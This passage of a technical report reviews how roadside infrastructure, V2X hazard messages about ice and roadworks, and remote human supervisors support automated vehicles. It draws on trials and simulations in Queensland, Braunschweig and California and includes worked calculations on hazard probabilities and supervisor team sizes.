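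Managing the handovers recovered some, but never all, of the lost capacity. It also reduced conflicts, which were most frequent when 20% to 40% of vehicles were automated. At those shares, many human drivers reacted to slowing automated cars, partly by changing lanes. With more automated cars, traffic became more uniform and conflicts fell. If this pattern holds on real roads, managed handovers would be most useful while Level 3 cars are still a minority.

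Alms and Wagner defined conflict loosely, counting any time to collision of up to eight seconds. That includes two cars 40 metres apart with a closing speed of 5 m/s, which most drivers would handle by easing off the accelerator, so the counts are better evidence of disturbed traffic than of crashes prevented.

The simulated drivers took over after seven seconds on average, and fewer than 3% needed more than 10 seconds. That average isn't optimistic, since it is well above the one in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis. But the few late drivers triggered manoeuvres lasting only one to three seconds, and nobody left a car standing in the lane. The simulation therefore covers the disturbance from successful handovers, while the runway trial covers only failed ones. Real roadworks would produce both, and two cars with unresponsive drivers might need the same free space.

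### The Australian tests

Roadside messages can also help a car that is not about to hand control to its driver. Hussain, Larue and colleagues tested this in Queensland with a Level 4 prototype in *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) Safety Study* (2023). They drove the prototype on a test track to collect data, then compared the car with and without messages in simulations.

In the first scenario, a lorry hides a pedestrian who is crossing at traffic lights. The lights send the car messages giving the location of the crossing and whether someone is on it. The car stopped before hitting the pedestrian with or without these messages, but the messages let it start slowing earlier and more smoothly, which made a rear-end crash about 20% less likely.

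Hussain and colleagues warn that even that benefit would probably shrink or disappear if the car followed IEEE 2846-2022, a standard published after they had collected their data. The standard sets out minimum assumptions that automated vehicles should make about other road users. A car that already allows for somebody stepping out from behind a lorry would presumably slow down with or without a message. iMOVE Australia's *Cooperative and Highly Automated Driving (CHAD) safety study* therefore calls the findings interim.

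The signal also did not transmit how long the light would stay green, so the car had to allow for a change at any moment and drove more slowly than it would have with that information.

In the second scenario, roadworks closed the car's lane. Hussain and colleagues found that existing hazard messages were suitable for warning a human driver but had too little detail for an automated car, so they added the driveable path, the speed limits and the shape of the road. With this information, the car changed lanes earlier and was much less likely to get stuck in the closed lane. The car didn't crash with or without the added information, and in both cases it obeyed the speed limit as long as the signs were visible or its map was current.

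The connected car also drove more aggressively, accepting shorter gaps and causing harder braking. Some of its success in changing lanes may come from that strategy, which the researchers could have adjusted, rather than from the message. Still, the message had a clear benefit here even though crashes did not change, because a car that gets past the roadworks by itself doesn't need help from a driver or a remote assistant.

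### Driving by instruction in Braunschweig

In the Australian tests, the car still planned its own path. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the FZI research centre went further and let infrastructure plan paths for cars at a public intersection in Braunschweig, Germany. This is called prescriptive cooperation, or Class D. In *Managed Automated Driving (MAD)*, Mizdrak, Lucente and colleagues say they believe their 2026 trial was the first of its kind on public urban roads.

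Cameras, radar and laser scanners on poles observe the intersection. A roadside computer combines their data with the cars' own messages, predicts how everyone will move, and plans non-conflicting paths for the automated cars. Each car checks the path it receives and follows it if the path passes. It also keeps its own path ready in case the messages stop.

Two research cars, each with a safety driver, drove in normal traffic. The delay between sending a car's position and receiving a matching path was typically 49.1 milliseconds and at most 68.9. A car at 50 km/h travels less than a metre in that time. No messages were lost while the monitored car was in the managed area. The cars braked at no more than 1.39 m/s² in the turns the researchers describe. The people on board did not notice when control passed to the infrastructure or back.

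These are measurements of comfort and communication. Mizdrak and colleagues did not compare the results with those of the same cars planning for themselves, so the trial cannot show that the intersection became safer. They also drove in favourable conditions and did not deliberately delay or block messages. The backup path is a sensible design, but it still needs to be tested on a slow network.

Such a test matters because even this small trial showed possible signs of congestion. The delay rose during one sequence, probably because the infrastructure was sending more messages about the objects it had detected. If the delay were as long as in Hasan and colleagues' simulation of a crowded channel, a car at 50 km/h would travel six metres before its instructions arrived, far enough to enter a crossing. A car needs a strict limit on the age of the instructions it follows, and has to switch to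 its own path once they exceed that limit.

### What the road operator becomes responsible for

An operator that gives advice has to keep its information accurate and its equipment working. If it assigns a car a space that is occupied, the car can still detect the obstacle and stop. The operator also decides where drivers will take over, which partly means choosing between safety and traffic flow. TransAID found that it is often difficult or impossible to optimise both, so someone has to decide which takes priority.

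Drivers and road operators may also prefer different timing for handover requests. An early request helps the operator spread out the handovers, but the driver has to drive for longer. When Alms and Wagner compared ways of timing the requests, average travel times differed by up to about 25%, and the methods that kept cars automated for longer tended to slow the traffic. A manufacturer that sells automated driving has a reason to prefer late requests, so a road operator can't assume that every car will follow its advice.

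With prescribed paths, the operator's software makes driving decisions. An error in the roadside sensors or predictions can then cause a steering or braking error. In Braunschweig, for example, the planner assumes that pedestrians keep walking at the same speed in the same direction, so it would mispredict the movement of a child running after a ball.

The car's own check catches some of these errors, but it is least effective when the car's view is blocked, which is also when roadside sensors are most useful. A car can reject a path that leads into a pedestrian its sensors detect. If a lorry hides the pedestrian and the roadside sensors miss them too, neither system will detect the danger. The operator would then have contributed to any collision, even though the car had accepted the path. Investigators would need records from both the car and the roadside computer to find out what each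 had detected.

### When the roadside unit is silent

Most roads have no roadside unit. Where one exists, a car that receives no messages from it cannot determine whether the road is clear or the equipment has failed. Regular status messages would reveal a failed radio, but not a camera that has stopped detecting pedestrians. A car must therefore never treat the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear.

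A Level 3 car also has to be able to reach the edge of its operating domain safely without help from the roadside. Suppose it can recognise roadworks from 200 metres away, gives its driver 10 seconds to take over while holding its speed, and then brakes at 4 m/s² if there is no response. It can stop in time only from about 60 km/h or less. To go faster, it has to start slowing as soon as it issues the request, recognise the roadworks sooner, or have a reliable map. A roadside message can provide the extra distance, but if the manufacturer relies on that message to justify a higher speed, the car is unsafe whenever the message fails to arrive. Uber made a similar mistake in Tempe by relying on its test driver to intervene.

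Many cars can also lose roadside support at once, for instance in a power cut like the one that knocked out traffic signals in San Francisco in December 2025. If every car then prompted its driver to take over, the failure would cause the mass handover the equipment was meant to prevent. Cars that can still drive safely using their own sensors should keep going, more slowly if necessary, and prompt the driver only when they reach a situation they can't handle.

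## How are road hazards reported, updated and withdrawn without a driver?

A roadside unit can only warn of a hazard after it has been detected, and the first to detect a new patch of ice is often a car that slips on it. Cars can already report ice automatically. Withdrawing the report is harder, because under European industry rules a report of ice can't be cancelled and remains active until it expires. A receiving car can tolerate unreliable reports if it responds by slowing gently and brakes hard only for what its own sensors detect. This works well when the hazard is a stopped vehicle, but less well for ice, which the sensors may not detect.

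### From a skid to a message

Suppose black ice has formed on a shaded stretch of rural road. The first equipped car to reach it brakes for a bend, its wheels begin to lock, and the anti-lock braking system (ABS) activates. The driver may notice only a shudder in the pedal, but the car has detected evidence that the road is slippery.

The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Triggering Conditions and Data Quality Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) sets out when evidence of a hazard justifies a message. The car must not be in reverse, and its engine, drivetrain and brakes must have no reported faults. ABS must be active for more than 200 milliseconds. The message then gets a quality score based on how the car detected the hazard.

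| What the car detects | Quality score |
|---|---|
| ABS active with brake pressure above 20% of maximum, and less than 50% of the deceleration expected on dry asphalt | 1 |
| The same, with less than 25% | 3 |
| The same, with less than 10% | 4 |
| ABS active with brake pressure below 20% of maximum | 5 |
| Friction coefficient below 0.3 for at least 5 seconds | 6 |
| Friction coefficient below 0.2 for at least 5 seconds | 7 |

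Similar rules cover cars that lose grip while accelerating. The consortium puts the friction coefficient, a measure of tyre grip, at 0.85 for dry asphalt, about 0.4 for snow or loose chippings, and below 0.2 for ice. Chippings offer about 47% of the grip of dry asphalt, so a car braking hard on them could send a message with a score of 1. A score of 3 requires a friction coefficient of roughly 0.2, which points to ice. The scores rank methods of detection, so a report with a score of 6 is not necessarily twice as likely to be right as one with a score of 3.

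The consortium's rules for fog give evidence from a driver a lower score than evidence from a sensor. A car travelling between 7 and 80 km/h can report fog if its driver has had the rear fog light and dipped headlights on for more than 20 seconds. This report scores 1, or 2 if the car is travelling below 60 km/h. A device that measures visibility can report fog after only five seconds, with a score of 3 or 4. The consortium chose the longer period for drivers to reduce the risk of misuse, but a driver who forgets to switch off the fog light in clear air would still meet the condition.

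### What the message contains

The European standards body ETSI defines the format of the hazard message in *TS 103 831 V2.2.1* (2024), and the consortium specifies what a car should enter for ice.

| Field | Entry for the patch of ice | Use to the receiving car |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Weather, poor adhesion | Indicates how to respond |
| Position | Where the car lost grip, with earlier detection points | Shows how far away the ice is |
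| Detection time | When the car lost grip | Starts the clock for expiry |
| Validity | 600 seconds, or 300 in urban areas | Sets when to delete the report |
| Quality | 1 to 7 | Helps to weigh the report |
| Identifier | The sender's temporary number and a sequence number | Matches updates to the original report |

The message also includes at least one path to the hazard, so a car on a parallel road can tell that the ice does not affect it. While the first car is still sliding, it sends updates that add detection points about every 10 metres. Once it regains grip, it sends a final update and from then on only repeats that update.

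ETSI lets the sender describe the location in two ways. An awareness area is a zone with the hazard somewhere inside it, which suits ice. A relevance zone is a point or stretch of road that the hazard occupies with high certainty, such as a closed lane. ETSI suggests that receivers use an awareness area to prepare for possible action, for instance by warning the driver. It mentions input to driving automation only for relevance zones. This makes sense because a report of ice somewhere within a kilometre doesn't give an automated car a specific place to brake.

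### How the report outlives the car's visit

A report of ice has to reach cars that arrive minutes later, whereas an emergency braking message is useful to the cars behind for a few seconds. Outside urban areas, the first car to report the ice repeats its message every second for five minutes. At 80 km/h it is then 6.7 km away, too far for its own radio to warn cars approaching the ice.

ETSI allows, but does not require, other equipped vehicles and roadside units to store the message and keep sending it near the ice until it expires. The report can also go to a traffic management centre, which passes it to roadside units close to the ice. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *Basic System Profile* maps between European hazard messages and other formats to help reports move between systems.

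Shared data services carry hazard reports to cars without a short-range radio. EU rules from 2013 require road operators and service providers to share certain safety information, including reports of slippery roads. A partnership called Data for Road Safety pools this information from vehicle makers, map companies and public authorities. Navigation services can then show the ice to drivers of those cars.

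Maintenance crews can use the same data. Synesis Partners' *5.9 GHz DSRC Vehicle-based Road and Weather Condition Application Messaging Requirements* describes an American research project that planned to use vehicles as moving weather sensors for traffic and maintenance managers. A manager who learns of the ice can send a gritting lorry, which does more for safety than repeating the warning.

Information about roadworks mostly travels the other way, from the operator to the cars. American road agencies publish work-zone feeds in a common format, the Work Zone Data Exchange, which gives the location, affected lanes, and start and end times. In Europe, *Use Cases C-ITS Corridor (NL)* (2015), from the Dutch road authority Rijkswaterstaat, covers both roadworks warnings and the collection of data from passing vehicles. If roadworks messages differed between countries, a car could misread a lane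 closure after crossing a border. According to a draft V2X law from the European Commission, 16 member states and the industry have made these messages consistent across countries and makes of car.

### What a second report adds

One report of ice may be a mistake. A second one makes ice much more likely, but only if it comes from a separate observation. Bayes' rule shows by how much:

odds of ice after a report = odds before × (chance of a report if there is ice ÷ chance of a report if there is none)

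The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose there is a 1% chance of ice on a stretch of road on a cold morning. If there is ice, an equipped car that crosses it sends a report 30% of the time, because many cars cross without braking. If there is no ice, the car sends a report 0.5% of the time. A report is therefore 60 times as likely with ice as without it. One report raises the odds of ice from 1:99 to 60:99, a probability of 38%. A second independent report multiplies the odds by 60 again.

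| Evidence (illustrative) | Probability of ice |
|---|---|
| No report yet | 1% |
| One report | 38% |
| Two independent reports | 97% |
| One report and a copy of it | 38% |
| Two reports, when half of all false reports come from loose chippings | 54% |
| One report, then five equipped cars that cross without reporting | 9% |

If the second car has only relayed the first car's message, it would have done so whether or not there was ice, so the probability stays at 38%. A receiver that treated the relayed message as a second observation would calculate a probability of 97% from a single skid.

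Two cars can also make the same mistake even if neither relies on the other's messages. Suppose half of all false reports come from loose chippings, and the next car to cross the chippings also has a 30% chance of reporting ice. A second report then raises the probability of ice only to 54%, even though both cars used their own sensors. More cars would not help much, because they would all be crossing the same chippings. Different evidence, such as a road temperature of 8°C, would settle the question much faster.

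Identifiers help receivers recognise copies of a report. ETSI recommends that each car that detects a hazard give its report its own identifier, and a vehicle that forwards the report keeps the original one. But a traffic centre can issue the same report under its own identifier, so the report appears to come from a second source. Cars also change their temporary numbers to protect their owners' privacy, so one car could appear to be two. The consortium reduces that risk by having a car ask to keep its number while it still detects the hazard. A shared service could also help by passing on how many separate cars reported the hazard.

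### Why a report of ice can only expire

ETSI provides two ways to withdraw a report early. The original sender can issue a cancellation, and another vehicle can issue a negation if it reaches the place and finds the hazard gone. ETSI gives melted black ice as an example of when a negation applies. However, ETSI makes both types of message optional, and the consortium forbids both for ice.

The consortium has good reason to be cautious, because the original sender has usually driven away and a later car that does not slip may have crossed the ice without braking. In the illustrative example, one car crossing without slipping lowers the probability of ice only from 38% to 30%. A mistaken negation would also remove the warning for everyone behind. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium (2025) does set conditions for cancelling wrong-way driver warnings, probably because a car can detect when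 it has stopped going the wrong way.

A report of ice expires after ten minutes, but the ice can last all morning, so the warning stays active only if other cars keep renewing it. Suppose 600 cars an hour use the road at random intervals and 1% of them have V2X. If all six equipped cars detected the ice, a valid report would exist about 63% of the time. If only one in five slipped enough to trigger a report, the figure would fall to 18%. A successful warning lowers the figure further, because drivers who slow down are less likely to trigger their ABS and renew the report.

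A longer validity period would close some of these gaps but keep more reports active after the ice has gone. If a lorry grits the road two minutes after the last skid, cars keep receiving a wrong warning for another eight minutes. A traffic centre could improve on a fixed timer by combining the reports with road temperatures and gritting records.

### Four errors and their costs

| Error | How it can happen with ice | Cost |
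|---|---|---|
| Missed report | No equipped car has slipped there yet | The next car arrives at full speed, as it would without V2X |
| False report | A car slips on chippings or has a faulty sensor | Cars slow for nothing, and drivers learn to ignore warnings |
| Misplaced report | The position is 50 metres out or on the wrong road | Cars slow too late, too early or not at all |
| Expired report | The ice outlasts the message, or a receiver keeps the message too long | The hazard becomes a missed one, or the report becomes a false one |

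Motorcycles add to the missed reports, because they usually lack the necessary sensors and the consortium does not expect them to report bad weather.

The consequences of a false report depend mostly on how the receiving car responds. Emergency braking for ice that isn't there could cause a rear-end crash. If the car instead slows from 90 to 60 km/h at 1.5 m/s² and then speeds up again at 1 m/s², it loses about 2.3 seconds. A car that only slows gently can therefore reasonably act on a report that is probably false.

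### Slowing on a report, braking on a detection

DLR, which helped run the Braunschweig trial, has designed an Early Hazard Processing System that works this way. *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* describes the system and reports tests of it. The system converts incoming reports into two values for the automated driving system (ADS): whether there is a hazard ahead and how far away it is. The ADS then operates in one of three states.

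| State | What puts the car in it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No relevant report, or no hazard found on arrival | Drives normally |
| Cautious | An external report of a hazard beyond sensor range | Slows within comfort limits to a lower speed and avoids unnecessary lateral manoeuvres |
| Fallback | Detection by the car's own sensors | Issues a takeover request, or performs a minimal risk or emergency manoeuvre |

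An external report can only make the car slow down before its sensors are close enough to check the hazard. The report can't trigger the fallback state by itself.

The car has to start slowing early enough to reach the cautious speed before the hazard comes within sensor range. The distance it needs for this is:

d = (v_normal² − v_cautious²) / (2a)

where a is the gentle deceleration. Slowing from 90 to 60 km/h at 1.5 m/s² takes 116 metres. If the sensors can detect a hazard at 75 metres, the car should start to slow 191 metres before the reported position. If it comes within 75 metres of that position and its sensors find nothing, it returns to normal driving.

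Hasan and colleagues at DLR argue that a car with this system is at least as safe as one without it in each of five cases. If the report is correct, the car reaches the hazard at a lower speed. If the report is false, the car slows, finds nothing and speeds up again. If there is no report, it drives as it would without the system. If the hazard is closer than reported, the car has already slowed at least partly when its sensors detect it. If the hazard is further away, the car may already be returning to its normal speed, so it is no worse off than a car without the system.

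They tested two of these cases in the driving simulator CARLA. An automated lane-keeping system drove along a motorway towards a stationary hazard that blocked its lane. It travelled at about 90 km/h, a speed comparable with that of the Level 3 system Mercedes-Benz sells. Its cautious speed was 60 km/h. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Speed when the sensors detected the hazard | Time to collision | Average deceleration needed |
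|---|---|---|---|
| No external report | 86.5 km/h | 3.10 s | 3.31 m/s² |
| Correct report | 59.6 km/h | 4.50 s | 1.27 m/s² |
| Hazard 50 m closer than reported | 71.5 km/h | 3.73 s | 1.96 m/s² |

The sensors detected the hazard at about 75 metres in every version, so the benefit came entirely from the lower speed. A correct report increased the time to collision by 45%, and even the misplaced one increased it by 20%. With either report, the car never needed to brake harder than 3 m/s², which the researchers treat as the limit of comfortable braking. Without a report, it needed to brake harder than that for most of the approach.

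These results follow almost directly from the speeds. Repeating the test ten times adds little, because the simulation barely varied between runs. The more useful finding is that an error of 50 metres removed only part of the benefit, though a much larger error could remove all of it.

False reports create some risk of a rear-end crash, although the researchers, who did not simulate them, argue that there is none because the car slows gently. Suppose a human driver follows the car one second behind, a gap of 25 metres at 90 km/h, and eventually brakes just as gently. Each second of delay before braking shortens the gap by 8.3 metres, so a driver who looks away for three seconds uses up the whole gap. The risk is far lower than with hard braking, but frequent false reports would expose many following drivers to it.

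The test also had only one lane and no other traffic, and the researchers assumed that every report came from a genuine source. They leave the problem of late and lost messages to future work.

In the ice example, the biggest problem is the rule for returning to normal speed, which assumes that sensors will detect any real hazard once the car is close enough. This is reasonable for a stopped lorry, but a camera or radar can easily miss black ice. The car would slow to 60 km/h, detect nothing at 75 metres and start to accelerate. At 1 m/s², it would reach the ice at about 75 km/h. With a friction coefficient of 0.2, it would need 109 metres to stop, compared with 71 metres from 60 km/h. For hazards that its sensors cannot reliably detect, the car should stay in the cautious state until it has passed the whole reported area.

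### Checking the sender, the content and the position

Authentication establishes who may send a message and whether anyone has altered it. The sender attaches a digital signature, and a certificate shows that a recognised authority has admitted the sender to the system. The certificate also limits which types of message the sender may send, so under ETSI's procedure the receiver discards any report of a hazard type the sender isn't permitted to report. The receiver also discards reports that have expired or are older than the version it already holds.

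A genuine car with a faulty wheel sensor can send a validly signed but false report of ice, so the receiver also needs plausibility checks. It can compare the report with the air temperature, the sender's recent positions and speeds, and what other cars nearby are doing. If dozens of cars are braking normally at the reported spot, the report is probably wrong. A central authority can look for senders whose reports repeatedly fail such checks. The CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium's *General documents* include a 2021 white paper on detecting and reporting such misbehaviour. In their survey of V2X safety, Zhang and colleagues propose that shared safety information include a measure of its credibility, the level of risk and the recommended time to act.

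An honest report can still give the wrong position. Nayak and Barth (2025), in *The Role of Integrity Monitoring in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, review methods for judging when a vehicle can trust its own position. Aviation and shipping have used such methods for satellite positioning since the 1980s. They rely on four quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Protection level | A distance that the position error should stay within, at a stated level of confidence |
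| Alert limit | The largest error the application can tolerate |
| Time to alert | The longest acceptable delay between a fault and the alert |
| Integrity risk | The probability that the error exceeds the alert limit without an alert |

If the protection level is 3 metres and the alert limit is 10 metres, the car can report a patch of ice that covers the whole road. It should not use the same position to report which lane is closed, because that requires an alert limit of less than half a lane's width. If the time to alert is five seconds, a car at 80 km/h can travel 111 metres before the alert, and every report it sends in that time could be misplaced.

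The receiver's position error adds to the sender's. If the two sideways errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres, their combined standard deviation is 2.1 metres. In lanes 3.5 metres wide, the receiver would then place a hazard from the middle of one lane in the wrong lane about 41% of the time. Nayak and Barth report that safety-critical applications generally need accuracy better than 0.2 metres. They also found few studies of integrity when vehicles share position data, as they do in every hazard message. Until methods for ensuring that integrity mature, cars should treat most V2V hazard reports as applying to the whole road.

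### Where people help and where they get in the way

A person is most useful when the software keeps making the same mistake. For example, a worn metal joint on a bridge might trigger the anti-lock brakes of passing cars every day. Each new report raises the software's estimate that the bridge is icy, because it wrongly treats the reports as independent. An operator at the traffic centre can catch the mistake because a camera provides a different kind of evidence. If it shows a dry road in July, the operator can block reports of ice from that spot until a crew repairs the joint.

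People can also judge reports that fit no standard type. If several cars swerve at the same place but none can classify the cause, an operator may recognise spilled grain or a flooded underpass. The cars can slow down while the operator decides, so a minute's delay does little harm.

People are less suited to routine updating. If someone has to phone in the patch of ice and an operator has to locate it and type it in, cars arrive without a warning for several minutes. The caller may also name the wrong junction, or the operator may pick the wrong carriageway. The first car's automatic report avoids these delays and includes a measured position.

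Roadworks cause the opposite problem, because people often open a record correctly and then forget to close it. If a crew finishes at three o'clock but the database shows the lane as closed until six, cars slow or change lanes unnecessarily, and a Level 3 car may issue a needless takeover request. The Work Zone Data Exchange lets agencies mark whether someone has verified the start and end times, but verified times can still become wrong if the crew leaves early.

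Automatic expiry is riskier for roadworks than for a false report of ice. If the crew runs late and nobody extends the warning, it disappears while people are still working in the road. A radio on the works trailer could instead broadcast the warning for as long as the trailer blocks the lane and cancel it when the trailer leaves. The operator would need to step in only if the trailer's reports and the planned times disagreed.

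## How many vehicles can one remote supervisor safely cover?

One remote supervisor can cover dozens of vehicles if each rarely needs help and they don't all need it at once. In a power cut, when many vehicles send requests together, the same person may manage only a handful. The number depends on how often vehicles need help, how long each request takes to resolve, and what a vehicle does when nobody is free.

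An operator at a traffic centre can take a minute to judge an unfamiliar hazard, because cars can slow down in the meantime. A car joining a motorway at speed needs a faster decision, so researchers have used merging to study how many vehicles a team of remote supervisors can cover.

### When a merging vehicle needs a human

*Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models automated vehicles that drive themselves except during dangerous merges. A remote human takes over only if the merging vehicle and a vehicle on the motorway could both reach the merge point within a set time, so nobody has to watch when the motorway is empty.

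The furthest a vehicle could travel in time t, accelerating as hard as it can, is:

d = v·t + ½ × (maximum acceleration) × t²

If the maximum acceleration is 1.5 m/s², a vehicle on the motorway at 30 m/s could cover 169 metres in five seconds, and one on the slip road at 20 m/s could cover 119 metres. The system therefore calls a human when the merging vehicle is within 119 metres of the merge point and a motorway vehicle is within 169 metres of it. This rule is cautious, because many such pairs would pass the merge point seconds apart.

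The supervisor drives the vehicle remotely until the merge is over, and the model assumes a fast connection. For remote staff who only give advice, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives typical one-way delays of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. With a 250-millisecond delay each way, a vehicle at 30 m/s would travel at least 15 metres between an event and the remote driver's correction.

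### How connected vehicles reduce the calls

Hickert and colleagues compare three kinds of automated vehicle. Unconnected vehicles share no information with other vehicles. Connected vehicles share their planned path, so the system only has to check that path, which covers much less road than everywhere they might go. Cooperative vehicles share their path and also make room, for instance by slowing to open a gap, which delays the traffic behind them.

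The model treats the motorway as a ring with several slip roads. The researchers estimate from the spacing of real junctions that each vehicle could reach about a tenth of the ring within the set time. Suppose 16 vehicles are at random, independent positions on the ring, and five of them are automated. If those five are unconnected, any of the 16 could be close enough to trigger a call, and the chance that at least one vehicle is close enough is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%.

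If the five are connected, only the 11 human-driven vehicles are still unpredictable, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 69%. (This ignores the small chance that a connected vehicle plans to be exactly at the merge point.) If the five are cooperative, a human-driven vehicle triggers a call only when no cooperative vehicle is between it and the merge point. A call therefore requires the vehicle nearest the merge point to be human-driven, which lowers the chance to 11/16 of 81%, or 56%.

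| Automated vehicles | Share their path | Make room | Merges that need a human, 5 of 16 automated | Merges that need a human, 12 of 16 automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconnected | No | No | 81% | 81% |
| Connected | Yes | No | 69% | 34% |
| Cooperative | Yes | Yes | 56% | 20% |

As automation spreads, more of the merging vehicles are automated, and each may call a supervisor. With unconnected vehicles, the total number of calls rises. With cooperative vehicles, it is proportional to the automated share times the human-driven share, so it peaks when half the traffic is automated and then falls. Hickert and colleagues also found that roughly equal mixes were the hardest to supervise, and that each supervisor could cover more cooperative vehicles as those vehicles became more common.

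In one of their comparisons, with 30% of vehicles automated, a team that could cover just over 90% of calls without cooperation covered 99.9999% with it. This gain is far larger than one would expect from the table. It depends partly on their assumption that human drivers bunch up behind the cooperative vehicles, which leaves more of the road clear, and also on how steeply the chance that every supervisor is busy drops once a team has spare capacity.

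### The chance that nobody is free

Let a be the load on the team, which is the arrival rate of requests multiplied by the mean time a supervisor spends on each. It equals the average number of supervisors who would be busy if there were always enough of them. With k supervisors, the share of requests that find nobody free is:

P = (a^k / k!) / Σ (a^i / i!), with i running from 0 to k

If 20 requests arrive each minute and each takes 30 seconds, the load is 10, which is enough work to keep 10 supervisors constantly busy. A team of 20 would miss about 0.19% of requests. If three times as many requests arrive, the load is 30 and the same team would miss about 38%. At least a third would go unanswered however well the team organised itself, because 20 supervisors can handle at most two-thirds of that load.

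Hickert and colleagues state this formula on the condition that requests arrive more slowly than a single supervisor can handle them, which keeps the load below one. The formula doesn't need this condition, because a vehicle that finds no supervisor free in this model goes unsupervised instead of waiting, so no queue can build up. If vehicles did queue, requests would need to arrive more slowly than the whole team could handle them, not more slowly than one supervisor could.

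The team is safe mostly because it has idle supervisors. At a load of 10, on average, half of the 20 supervisors are idle. Hickert and colleagues also make a rough estimate that assumes no idle time. If an 18-minute highway trip needs one minute of supervision, one supervisor could cover 18 vehicles, provided that each merge began just as the last one ended. Twenty supervisors would then cover 360 vehicles at a load of 20, but if requests arrived at random, 16% of them would come when nobody was free. Getting back to 0.19% would mean covering only 180 vehicles, or nine per supervisor.

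Large teams waste less of this time. Two separate teams of ten, each with a load of five, would miss 1.8% of their requests, while a combined team of 20 would miss 0.19%. These team sizes include only supervisors who are at their desks. The self-driving lorry company Aurora (2026) told the US Senate that its remote assistants work 12-hour shifts and must leave their workstations during breaks. If two of the 20 supervisors are on a break, the share of missed requests rises to 0.71%.

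### A simulated day in three Californian counties

The original model used a ring road and assumed traffic rates. Hickert, Yan and Wu (2024), in *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets*, replaced these with a simulation of interstate traffic in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties. They used road sensor data to reconstruct Wednesday 1 August 2018, and counted second by second how many automated vehicles at 1,097 merge points met the condition for human supervision.

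They repeated the day for each kind of automated vehicle, with 25%, 50% and 75% of traffic automated. The table gives the largest number of supervisors needed at any moment. The last column shows that number if each automated vehicle has its own supervisor for as long as it is on the interstate.

| County and automated share | Unconnected | Connected | Cooperative | One person per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
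| Los Angeles, 25% | 32 | 29 | 25 | 5,067 |
| Los Angeles, 50% | 48 | 41 | 36 | 10,181 |
| Los Angeles, 75% | 67 | 49 | 38 | 15,329 |
| Orange, 25% | 24 | 22 | 24 | 3,406 |
| Orange, 50% | 45 | 37 | 30 | 6,785 |
| Orange, 75% | 59 | 41 | 37 | 10,025 |
| San Bernardino, 25% | 22 | 20 | 20 | 3,400 |
| San Bernardino, 50% | 35 | 27 | 33 | 6,813 |
| San Bernardino, 75% | 49 | 30 | 30 | 10,171 |

In Los Angeles at 50% automation, 36 people could therefore have covered every dangerous merge by cooperative vehicles, or one person for each 283 vehicles on the road at the peak. Most of this reduction comes not from cooperation but from assuming that automated vehicles need no supervision between merges. That assumption lowers the number of supervisors from 10,181, or one per vehicle, to the 60 needed to cover every merge. Calling a human only when two vehicles could meet lowers it to 48, and cooperation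 lowers it to 36.

Cooperative vehicles needed the fewest supervisors at the peak in seven of the nine settings, although in two of those, both in San Bernardino, they tied with connected vehicles that did not cooperate. In the other two, the connected vehicles needed fewer supervisors, 22 rather than 24 in Orange County at 25% automation and 27 rather than 33 in San Bernardino at 50%. Hickert and colleagues suggest that cooperation may matter less in San Bernardino because it is sparsely populated.

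The higher peak for cooperative vehicles in Orange County looks like chance. On average over the day, they needed fewer supervisors than connected vehicles (5.8 compared with 6.3). The peak is the worst second of a single simulated day, so a few merges that happen to coincide can raise it. In San Bernardino at 50%, both types needed an average of 7.3 supervisors, so cooperation brought no benefit there even on average.

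A difference in how the vehicles make room may also contribute. In the original model, a cooperative vehicle slows down and holds back the drivers behind it, whereas in the simulation it changes lanes when there is space. A human driver behind it can then reach the merge point unobstructed and trigger the call that the lane change was supposed to prevent.

The researchers also compared how much more reliably the same team could cover cooperative vehicles than unconnected ones. They sized the team for the cooperative vehicles' peak demand and applied the loss formula to the busiest hour. Cooperation improved reliability by one order of magnitude (a tenth as many missed requests) at 25% automation, four at 50% and six at 75%. The average gain of 3.67 orders is therefore a poor guide to the early years, when few vehicles would be cooperative.

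These reliability figures are less certain than the peak counts. The loss formula requires the rate at which a supervisor completes tasks, but the follow-up defines that quantity as the average time per task. This may be only a notation error, but if it carried over into the calculation, the reliability gains would be wrong. The peaks would not be affected, because they come from counting vehicles in the simulation.

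### Five seconds to take over

In the California simulation, a supervisor has five seconds to take control. Hickert and colleagues justify this partly with the meta-analysis of takeover times by Zhang and colleagues, in which most of the average times were below five seconds. But the participants in those studies were sitting in the vehicle, whereas a remote supervisor may have been looking at another vehicle a moment earlier.

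They also cite Cruise, whose remote staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds. A supervisor who took three seconds to answer would have two of the five seconds left to understand the traffic and begin to steer. The follow-up predicts that supervisors will have considerably more than five seconds in practice, because vehicles rarely accelerate as hard as the rule assumes. In the earlier example, however, the motorway vehicle would cover its 169 metres in 5.6 seconds at a steady speed, which adds only 0.6 seconds.

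The original study cites evidence that people need five to eight seconds to take control safely. Allowing eight seconds would lengthen the motorway vehicle's reach from 169 to 288 metres, so more merges would need a human and each would occupy a supervisor for longer. The follow-up also omits time between tasks. If a supervisor spends ten seconds on a merge and another ten getting oriented, the load doubles. For the team of 20 that began with a load of 10, the share of missed requests would rise from 0.19% to 16%.

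In both studies, reliability means only that a human was available. Suppose supervisors mishandle 1% of the merges they take over. If they cover 99.9% of dangerous merges, about 1.1% are either unsupervised or mishandled. Raising coverage to 99.9999% reduces that to 1.0%. Beyond a certain point, reducing supervisors' mistakes therefore improves safety much more than adding supervisors does. Hickert and colleagues acknowledge that safety in their model is still subject to human error. Also, an unsupervised merge will not always end in a crash.

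### When the requests came together

The loss formula also assumes that requests arrive independently, so one vehicle's need for help doesn't make another's more likely. That assumption fails when one event affects many vehicles. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many of its traffic lights, leaving every Waymo car in the area with the same problem.

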